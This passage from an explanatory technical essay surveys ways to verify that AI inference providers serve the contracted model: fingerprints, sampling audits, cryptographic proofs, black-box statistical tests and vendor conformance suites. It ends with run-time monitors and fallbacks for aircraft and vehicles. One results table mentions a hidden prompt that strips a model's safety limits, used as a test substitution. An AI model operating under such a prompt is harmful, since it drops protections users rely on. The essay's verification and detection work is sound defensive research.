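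On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit weights from 2 tokens and the 8-bit cache from about 16, while Token-DiFR needed 300 and several thousand. It also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy, but the provider has to change its serving software to compute and send the fingerprints.

Either kind of fingerprint shows that the right model processed the answer, but not that the model wrote it or that the software followed the sampling rules. A model can process text that a person or another model wrote, and the resulting activations will be genuine. Ong and colleagues list this as a limit of TOPLOC.

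Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheating provider would still have to run the correct model to get a valid fingerprint, and would save nothing. This claim seems a little too strong, since by their own figures processing a text takes only a third to a fifth of the work of generating one. For important uses, they recommend checking both the activations and the seeded tokens.

### How many answers to check

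Nobody needs to replay every answer. If a share p of a provider's answers is bad and a checker picks n at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of answers are bad, checking 20 at random finds at least one bad answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and checking 44 raises this to 99%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 20 checks work about as well for a service that gives a billion answers a day as for one that gives a thousand.

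The rarer bad answers are, the more checks it takes to find one. If 1% are bad, 20 checks have an 18% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic's routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and finding a fault that rare with 95% probability takes 373 checks.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad answer and that the provider treats checked requests like any others. If a check recognises a bad answer only with probability d, p becomes p × d and the number of checks needed rises.

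### When the weights are secret

All these methods need a trusted copy. If the weights are secret, nobody outside the provider can make one, so the provider has to supply evidence itself. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI service security in *From Models to Services* and found that customers cannot use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless that provider cooperates.

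Zhou and colleagues also define what such evidence should establish, which they call *service integrity*. The outputs must be within an agreed distance of what the contracted model would produce, allowing for numerical noise, and the bill must match the number of tokens the service actually used. The second condition matters because many services charge for reasoning that the customer never sees.

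In most of these schemes, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later produce different weights that match it. When a customer questions an answer, the provider proves that the committed weights produced it. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this with mathematics alone, convincing the checker that the computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

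Such proofs have been extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needed 986 seconds per token for one of its steps on a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer. Most of the older systems also replaced the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove things about. They therefore proved what a simplified model would have output, while customers got their answers from the real one. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the two models can choose different ones, and then even an honest provider has no valid proof of its answer.

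*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary arithmetic and requires proofs of only a few answers. The provider commits to a high-precision version of its model. The provider's software records the logits behind each choice, about 1 kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a commitment to this record along with the answer. An auditor poses as a normal customer and asks for a proof only after the answer has arrived, when the provider can no longer change the record.

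The proof shows that the recorded logits lead to the tokens in the answer. It also covers a replay in which the high-precision model runs on the same tokens and produces a second set of logits. The auditor learns only how far apart the two sets are. One way to measure this is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sets give. If one model gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1.

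For Llama 3 70B, the distance was above 0.1 for about one token in 6,000 when the provider used 16-bit arithmetic, as promised. The rate was one in 60 with 8-bit arithmetic and one in nine with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. These differences are large, but a single answer contains few such tokens. Across four models and three sets of questions, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit answers and 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model.

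A low detection rate is enough to catch a cheating provider if there are many audits. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on 10% of answers and a test that detects 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. They would tolerate up to three flagged answers in 3,000 audits a day to protect honest providers. The cheating provider would exceed that limit on about one day in three, so it would be very unlikely to stay within it for a month. An honest provider would exceed it less than once in ten million days, if the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000. The researchers extrapolated that rate because they saw no false alarms in the few thousand answers they tested.

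Recording the logits slowed the service by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answers, and in the prototype they were not zero-knowledge. The replay ran in a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that is meant to be secure even against the machine's owner. An auditor who relies on the enclave has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Rounding limits inside a proof

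*FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) describes a system that needs no trusted hardware and comes closest to Direct3D's way of defining correctness. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule, and a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation. The serving software runs as usual and records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. Afterwards, a separate program picks some of these operations at random and proves that each output is within its limit.

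For a dot product of two lists a and b, the limit has the form

|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + …)

where γ depends on the number format and on how many roundings a number can pass through. Take the earlier sum, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1. The absolute values add up to 200,000,002. With 32-bit numbers and three rounded additions, γ is about 0.00000018, so the computed answer may be off by about 36. The correct answer is 2, but 0, 1 and even 16 are acceptable, just as they are under Direct3D. A fixed tolerance would not work, because whatever its size, some honest calculation with enough cancellation would exceed it.

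Microsoft tested its limits on sample inputs before a graphics card went on sale, while Song applies its limits to the numbers behind an actual answer. Each check starts from the inputs that the serving software recorded for that operation, so errors from earlier operations don't build up. Checking operations separately turned out to be essential. When Song tried to check a whole layer at once in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the permitted error was typically about 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer makes to its numbers. Any output would have passed, as with WebGPU's tangent near 90 degrees.

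The limits are tight, but honest arithmetic stayed within them in testing. In a first test with two small models, none of 392,928 blocks of arithmetic exceeded its limit, although one reached 99.4% of it. A later test on five models covered another 3.8 million blocks and rows without a false alarm.

Song first had to loosen the limit for one function because a real run exceeded it. A default setting in PyTorch also broke the method's arithmetic rules by letting the chip keep some partial sums in 16 bits. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of multiplication exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31, so an honest provider with that setting would have failed the check. Switching to compliant arithmetic slowed the service by 1.2% to 2.7%.

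Simulated 8-bit weights were easy to find. Every multiplication that used them broke its limit, typically by a factor of 55 or more.

### What the proof guarantees, and what it costs

The spot-check formula also determines how many operations the program has to sample. FlashProve-Next draws them from three pools: reading the prompt, writing the answer, and choosing tokens. If there were only one pool, a provider given a 10,000-token prompt could write an entire 500-token answer with a cheaper model and still leave about 95% of the pool correct, because writing the answer is only about 5% of the work.

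By default, the program takes 105 samples from each pool, or 315 in total. It needs more than the 20 checks that were enough to find a 10% fault because no outsider picks the samples. The program derives them from the answer and the recorded data, which lets anyone verify the proof later but also lets a dishonest provider try many versions in private until one gets a lucky draw. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of a pool is bad, one attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is about one in two trillion. When an outsider supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its record, 51 samples per pool are enough for a weaker guarantee of one in a million.

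The guarantee only applies when at least half of the compute in a pool, or at least half of the tokens, is wrong. Smaller amounts of cheating are still risky, because a bad operation ruins the proof if the program samples it. Song chose this threshold with crude ways of saving money in mind, such as replacing the model, which makes nearly all of the computation bad. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work.

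A provider can also skip some computation while staying within the rounding limits. In long texts, many earlier tokens have so little influence on the next one that leaving them out changes the result by no more than rounding does. Song puts the saving at up to 37% of the computation at about 32,000 tokens. This is an upper bound because it assumes the provider knows in advance which tokens don't matter.

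Song used the proof checker Lean to verify parts of the security argument. The rest depends on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has yet formally connected the program that builds the proofs to the argument Lean checked.

Proofs take much longer to make than to check. For a complete reply from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the first version took 3,878 seconds to produce a proof and 12.0 seconds to check it. A newer version took 570 seconds and 10.8 seconds, on a different graphics card and with 153 samples instead of 315. The reply took 5.5 seconds to generate, so the newer version took about 103 times as long to prove it. A provider that proved one reply in 100 would therefore roughly double its computing. The increase would be larger for a busy provider, because serving many customers at once greatly reduces the computing time per reply.

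## What can a customer learn from the outputs alone?

Replay with a shared seed works only if the provider accepts a seed and uses it in a known way. Most customers get only text back, but they can still collect many answers and estimate how likely the reference model would be to produce such a collection.

### Comparing two collections of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, from both the service and the reference weights, and then computes the distance between the two collections. If the distance is larger than chance would explain, the service is probably running something else.

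Their best measure of distance counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

distance = (agreement between two reference answers) + (agreement between two service answers) − 2 × (agreement between one of each)

Suppose two reference answers have the same token at 24% of positions on average, two service answers at 30%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 22%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.10. If the service were running the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0.

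To set the threshold, the checker draws both collections from the reference, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of these pairs exceed, so an honest service fails about one test in 20.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models with known changes, such as 4-bit weights, 8-bit weights, or a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in a mix of five languages, and stopped each answer at 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, the test's median *power* (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but this matters less because most people accept either.

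The test also detected retraining. The researchers trained a model further on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, the model's continuations of Wikipedia extracts had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time.

### The survey of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with either the 16-bit or the 32-bit weights that Meta had released. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each test cost less than a dollar.

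Some of the distances were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers also seemed less varied. For one passage about a book, all three of its published continuations named the same publisher and year, while three from the reference weights did not. A lower temperature could cause that as easily as a different model could.

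A long distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were. Passing doesn't rule out changes either, since Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization and all of its endpoints passed. (One of the three researchers is a co-founder of Together.ai, which the paper declares.)

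These results are old. Anyscale closed the endpoints in question in August 2024, and the other companies have had more than two years to change their software. But the problem has persisted. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis still found 24 of 103 endpoints below its reference.

### Ranking each answer

A provider might notice a customer who asks the same question ten times, since that is unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asks each question only once and takes its questions from real conversations with ChatGPT.

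For each of 100 prompts, the checker gets one answer from the service and generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. The copy then scores all 101. At each position, it ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely and records the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer that always uses the most likely token scores 0, and less likely tokens raise the score.

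The checker then calculates the share of the copy's answers that scored lower than the service's answer, splitting ties at random. If the service runs the same model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so across 100 prompts about ten of the shares should fall in each tenth of the range. A service that chooses unlikely tokens too often will have too many shares near 1, and one with a low temperature will have too many near 0. The checker uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the spread is too uneven to be chance.

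The customer pays for only 100 short answers, but the checker has to generate 10,000 on its own machines. The checker also needs the copy's logits, though not the provider's.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. They varied the share of substituted requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the chance of detection over that range.

| Substitute | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
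|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.586 | 0.392 |
| 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Same model with a hidden prompt that removes its safety limits | Not tested | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.858 to 0.893 |

A perfect test would score 1. The researchers allowed false alarms in 5% of tests, so raising the alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The method did no better than that on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. The hidden prompts changed the answers far more and were easy to detect.

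The method of Gao and colleagues did slightly better on some of the 8-bit versions and worse on most of the rest. It also had trouble with Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, which left out the space at the start of every answer. The method's distance measure compares answers position by position, so a missing space shifts everything after it, and the test detected a difference every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test detected a difference only 21% of the time. The missing space had hardly affected the ranking method. Both methods found clear differences in the Llama endpoints of two other companies, Nebius and Novita.

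Karvonen and colleagues point out that both methods test only whether the answers fit the reference's probabilities, while replay with a shared seed tests each choice.

### When only a few answers are bad

Low rates of substitution are especially hard to detect this way. If a share q of the answers comes from another model, the average properties of the service's answers move only a fraction q of the way towards that model's. The distance that Gao and colleagues use is a squared quantity, so it shrinks to q² of what it would be if every answer came from the other model. If one answer in ten does, the distance is a hundredth of that full size.

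The random error in the estimated distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. The checker therefore needs about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250, to have the same chance of noticing. If only 0.8% of answers are bad, as with Anthropic's routing bug at first, it needs more than 15,000 times as many.

If bad answers are ten times rarer, catching one by replaying a sample of answers takes only about ten times as many checks. A test for an overall shift needs a larger increase in samples, because it doesn't check whether any particular answer is bad.

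### One-word answers

A much cheaper test relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner used ten such requests, including a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip, and wrote each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The answers to all 40 versions form a model's fingerprint. In July 2026, he collected fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The survey's total of about 326,000 requests cost $34.44, because each answer is only a word long.

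The distance between two fingerprints is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no answer in common. If one model always outputs "heads" for a coin flip and another does so half the time, their divergence on that question is 0.31. Over the full set of questions, the distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between two different models.

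A checker accepts a provider's claim if the distance is below a threshold. With all 40 questions, Bruckner could choose a threshold that wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of the others. At that rate, a checker who tested 1,000 honest endpoints would wrongly reject about 73. With eight questions and about 120 requests in all, both error rates were 10.6%, which is very good for 120 words of output.

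Those figures also come from a fairly easy task. The genuine pairs came from the same endpoints, and the false ones were entirely different models, which are easier to recognise than a slightly damaged copy. When Bruckner compared the same model at two providers, the typical distance rose to 0.23. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner lists harmless explanations for such gaps, including updated weights and quantization that the model's maker allows. He had no trusted copies of these models, so he could tell that two providers differed but not which was right.

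The method doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, because the hidden reasoning changes which word comes out. Bruckner therefore left these models out of the survey.

### Closed models

Gao's and Zhu's methods need the model's weights to produce reference answers. If a reseller offers a closed model, a customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own service, as Bruckner suggests. But a customer who buys directly from the maker has no second source to compare against.

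Gao and colleagues propose using the service's own earlier answers as the reference. The customer saves a collection of answers today and runs the same test against new answers next month. This can reveal an unannounced change, but it can't show whether the change was for the worse. If the service was already faulty when the customer saved the answers, the faulty answers become the standard, and a repair will look like a fault. The customer also has to save the first collection before anything seems wrong.

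When many providers claim to run the same model, a customer can compare each provider's answers with the majority's instead of with a trusted copy's. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Trust, but Verify* for Gaia, a network in which individuals run models on their own computers. They asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The distance between different models' answers was on average at least 32 times the typical scatter within one model's answers, so a computer running the wrong model should stand out. The method assumes that most of the network is honest and correct. If most members installed the same faulty software, the few members without the fault would stand out instead.

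### Moonshot's test for other providers

The closest thing in AI to Microsoft's certification of graphics cards is a public test from Moonshot AI, described in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them, in competition with other companies that run the same weights. After it released Kimi K2, users reported that the model called tools less reliably on some of those companies' services, and Moonshot responded with the test.

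The test sends the same 4,000 requests to a provider and to Moonshot's official service. Each request comes with a list of tools that the model may use. The first measure is whether the provider's version calls a tool on the same requests as the official one:

agreement = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (official calls + provider's calls)

The second measure is the share of the provider's tool calls that follow the required format. The receiving program can't use a call with a missing field, even if calling a tool was the right decision.

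Moonshot also had to decide how much disagreement to allow. It ran its official service several times and found that the results differed quite often between runs, because the model samples its tokens at random. For K2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, agreement between official runs averaged 76%, with a low of 75.81%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For another version, K2-0905, agreement averaged 84% and the pass mark is 80%.

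Like Token-DiFR's threshold, these marks come from measuring how much correct runs vary. But the pass mark for K2 Thinking is three points below the average of the official results, which all stayed within a fraction of a point of that average. Moonshot says only that it believes a score above 73% is acceptable.

The scale is also narrower than it looks. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests. A broken service that called a tool on every single request would score

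2 × 1,958 / (1,958 + 4,000) = 66%

so the whole distance between that service and a perfect one is about ten points. Something close to this happened in the results of 15 November 2025. A provider called Chutes made 3,657 tool calls and scored 68.1%.

That day, 11 of the 13 K2 Thinking deployments outside Moonshot passed, as did 12 of the 14 for K2-0905. But the pass mark applies only to the first measure, so Together passed for K2-0905 with 28% of its tool calls in the wrong format, while Groq failed with all of its calls in the right format.

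### Finding the fault

A developer working with vLLM used Moonshot's test much as game developers used REF. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how he ran K2-0905 on vLLM and got 218 usable tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The weights were the same, so the fault had to be elsewhere in the setup.

He began by replacing one layer. Serving software normally turns a conversation into a single text for the model, using a template that comes with the weights. He built that text himself and sent it to vLLM ready-made. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant that the main fault was in how vLLM applied the template. He eventually found three faults:

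- **A missing marker.** The text should have ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds it only on request, and vLLM dropped the request because, for security reasons, it passed on only those options that the template's code declared by name. Without the marker, the model tended to carry on the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- **A garbled empty message.** When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list containing an empty text. The template expected plain text, so it printed the list's programming code into the conversation.
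- **A parser that was too strict.** Each tool call needs an identifier such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", and vLLM then threw away the whole call, even if the rest of it was correct.

All three faults were outside the model's arithmetic. Two corrupted the text before it reached the model, and the third discarded good output afterwards.

The test data also contributed to the third fault. Some recorded conversations contained badly formed identifiers, and the model copied their style. Moonshot's official service renames all such identifiers before they reach the model, so it never had the problem.

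After repairs to the template, vLLM called a tool on 1,325 requests and the official service on 1,274. Both called a tool on about 1,086 of the same requests. That gives a score of 83.6%, almost exactly what the official service scores against itself. But only 1,007 of vLLM's 1,325 calls were valid. Many of the others called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available.

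The official service avoids this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from choosing tokens that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had nothing equivalent at the time. Part of the official service's perfect score therefore came from software that Moonshot had not published with the weights, and a provider could run those weights without error and still score well below the reference.

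### Six tests instead of one

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with a new model, K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd results users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Others were harder to explain, and Moonshot found differences between its own service and other companies' to be widespread. It chose six tests that fail in different ways:

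| Test | What the service has to do | Faults it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the model's required sampling settings | Wrong or ignored settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | Basic faults in handling images, within about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems, with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantization that short answers hide |
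| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | The faults described above |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole programming tasks as an agent | Faults that build up over many steps |

A service must pass the first test before the others begin. EvalScope, a general testing program, includes a version called *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. It prompts the model to say "OK" while varying five settings, including the temperature. The service must accept the correct value of each setting and reject a wrong one with an error message. Direct3D's compiler likewise rejects some shaders whose results would be ill-defined.

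The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot publishes its own scores as targets, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025. It also gives other companies early access to new models so they can test their software before customers use it. It plans to publish a table of results because it expects providers to take more care if everyone can see their scores. It has not released the SWE-Bench part, which needs a special protected environment.

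### OpenAI's open model

OpenAI had a similar experience with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that MLPerf later adopted. Shortly after the model's release in August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran each provider's version 32 times on 30 competition mathematics problems. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% at six providers, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

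Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Customers who asked for high effort got medium effort without warning. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Amazon's fell from 83.3% to 80% over the same period, a difference of one problem. A test of whether a service accepts a setting would not have caught Azure's fault, because the service accepted the setting and then ignored it.

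Willison wrote that a conformance suite would help enormously, and that it would be easy to make if models were deterministic. He then learned that OpenAI had already put a compatibility test in the model's public repository to help providers check things like their tool-calling templates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page also lists a guide to verifying implementations, with a warning that getting the models to perform as expected may take some time. The repository also includes a set of mathematics problems. Willison's *TIL* describes running it on a laptop against the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about three and a half hours.

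The same repository has something very like REF. According to a copy of its documentation, OpenAI's *gpt-oss* code for running the model consists largely of reference implementations meant for teaching, and OpenAI does not expect anyone to use them in production.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Microsoft wrote the rules and the tests for Direct3D, but other companies made the graphics cards. Moonshot AI supplies the reference and the pass mark, but it also competes with the companies it grades. In the newsletter announcing the test for K2 Thinking, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot also told readers that its official service gives "a major performance boost" for tool calls.

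There is no sign that Moonshot has rigged the test, and it has helped other providers catch up. Its engineers repaired the template during vLLM's investigation, and it instructs providers to rename old identifiers and force tool calls into the right format. Half of the 4,000 requests are public, along with the official service's decisions, so anyone can repeat much of the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages these 2,000 requests with the same 73% mark.

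The arrangement still affects what a score means, because the tool-calling test treats whatever the official service did as the right decision. If that service searched the web to answer a question the model could have answered without it, a provider whose version answered directly would lose marks. The mathematics problems don't have this weakness, because their correct answers don't depend on who runs the model, although Moonshot's score is still the target.

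An independent body could hold the reference and choose the tolerance, but nothing requires a provider to accept its checks. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, clause by clause, with what customers need from an AI service. None covered, from the customer's side, whether the provider runs the model it sells.

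## Can the reference take over when the deployed system fails?

WARP can stand in for a graphics card because both follow the same Direct3D specification. Without WARP, developers who wanted a program to run on any computer had to write their own software rasterizer and tune the program for it. Microsoft built WARP so that the same drawing code could run on hardware or in software, with much the same testing for both. When WARP takes over, the charts in a spreadsheet, for example, look the same but take longer to appear.

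A fallback like this has to do the same task as the main system, run fast enough to be useful, and have a reliable signal to take over. WARP does the same task almost perfectly, though too slowly for most games. The signal to switch to it works only for obvious failures, such as a missing driver. A card that draws slightly wrong colours keeps running until a person notices and switches to WARP.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

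Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a capable controller that has not been proved safe with a simple one that has. A monitor normally lets the capable controller run the machine, but switches to the simple one when there is danger. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

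Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a new sorting program is fast but may have bugs. After it runs, a short check tests whether the list is in order and nothing is missing. If the check fails, the system sorts the original list with BubbleSort, a slow method that is simple enough to prove correct. The final list is right whatever the new program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if the "program" were a person sorting by hand.

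A badly sorted list does no harm if the check catches it before anyone uses it. A moving vehicle is harder to protect, because the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a crash.

Suppose an unproven program drives a vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the simple controller can only brake, which reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. For a speed v, a braking rate a and a total delay t, the monitor has to switch when the distance falls below

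v² / 2a + vt = 400 / 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 50 metres

The monitor has to switch at 49 metres, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and the driving program may have been about to brake by itself. Once the vehicle is within 40 metres at full speed, braking can no longer stop it in time.

The calculation depends on road conditions. If rain halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop. A monitor that still waits until the obstacle is 50 metres away could start braking with 40 metres left, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Always switching at 90 metres would prevent this, but on dry roads it would often interrupt a program that was driving well.

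According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, the key to reliability is a simple core that can keep the critical functions going. The slides also explain that dividing a development budget among several different complex controllers, in the hope that they won't all fail together, can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the design.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

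Engineers normally certify aircraft software by showing, before it flies, that they developed every part with enough care. That is difficult for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, describes an approach called *run-time assurance*, which lets an aircraft use an unproven component if certified components monitor it during flight and can take over.

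The standard distinguishes the *predefined bounds* from the *trigger threshold*. The bounds are the limits of safety, and a system that crosses them has failed. The threshold lies inside the bounds, and the monitor switches when the system reaches it. For the vehicle on a dry road, the bound is 0 metres from the obstacle and the threshold is 50 metres.

Designers also have to work out where the protection applies:

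coverage = (situations a recovery function can handle) ∩ (situations a monitor can judge)

At 30 metres per second, the vehicle needs 105 metres to stop on a dry road, including the distance it travels during the delay. If its sensor has a range of only 100 metres, that speed is outside the coverage even though the brakes work. ASTM requires designers to use the system only within its coverage and to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. It also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

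Run-time assurance lets engineers upgrade the complex component with less recertification, because the safety case depends on the parts around it. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed component.

The standard's main example is a ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. Here the unproven component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, steers the aircraft away from the ground, and returns control once the flight path is clear.

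This fallback does less than WARP. The autopilot saves the aircraft but doesn't fly the mission, and emergency braking doesn't get a vehicle to its destination. A recovery function can be simple enough to prove correct because it only has to keep the system safe.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

A fallback can do the whole job when engineers already have an exact reference, as they did for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. ACAS Xu chooses among five instructions, called *advisories*. One is "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and the other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right.

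The original system uses a table calculated in advance. Each entry describes a situation by seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both, and lists a score for every advisory. The drone finds the entry nearest to its current situation and follows the advisory with the best score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of 120 million situations and 600 million scores. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after designers had cut an earlier version to a 180th of its size. Older certified aircraft computers needed something smaller than about 120 megabytes.

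Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to estimate the scores. Small errors in the scores matter only if they change which advisory ranks first, so the training most heavily penalised errors that could change the ranking in this way. With this penalty, the network matched the table's advisory in 90–94% of the situations that called for a turn, compared with 72–74% without it. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which they attribute to the network smoothing out artefacts of the table's grid.

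A later version split the work among 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. In Boniol, Brunel and colleagues' *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), five of these networks matched the table in 92–99% of the situations where no action was needed, but in only 57–70% of those that called for a turn. Most situations need no action, so an overall average would have hidden the poor match on turns.

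The low figures may partly reflect a change of reference. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million situations each, or nearly 450 million in total, compared with 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues compressed. If the networks learned from an earlier table, some mismatches are differences between the two tables.

### Checking the networks

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can miss rare failures. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore used a program to search for any input that breaks a stated rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the chosen range, including those between the table's grid points.

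The search is possible because of how the networks calculate. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Once the program knows which nodes are at 0, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic, which standard methods can solve. Each network has 300 nodes and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, but Reluplex can rule out most of them without trying them one by one. (It used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors kept its proofs from being completely watertight.)

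Katz and colleagues checked ten rules. Under one, if the aircraft were far apart vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the network had to repeat it or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input that broke this rule, and the network's advisory for that input also differed from the table's. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

Rules about single advisories don't show whether the aircraft will avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near collisions, second by second, to find encounters that led to them. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. They usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the way of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network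 steered it back into that aircraft's path.

Such encounters are rare. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 on average. When the altitudes differed at the start, the average was below 0.1. The study covered only the networks, so it doesn't show whether the table would have avoided the same collisions.

### Keeping part of the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed a hybrid that uses the networks where they agree with the table and the table everywhere else. They divided the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. A network passes on a box if every advisory it could give inside the box matches the table's advisory at one of the corners. For example, if the table's advisory is "strong left" at every corner, the network must give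 "strong left" throughout the box.

A fast program first calculated a range certain to contain all of the network's possible scores in a box. The range could be too wide, so this test could prove that the network agreed with the table but not that it disagreed. Reluplex and another exact solver then examined the undecided boxes, which took two days or more. The hybrid stores the table's entries for every box where the researchers could not confirm agreement.

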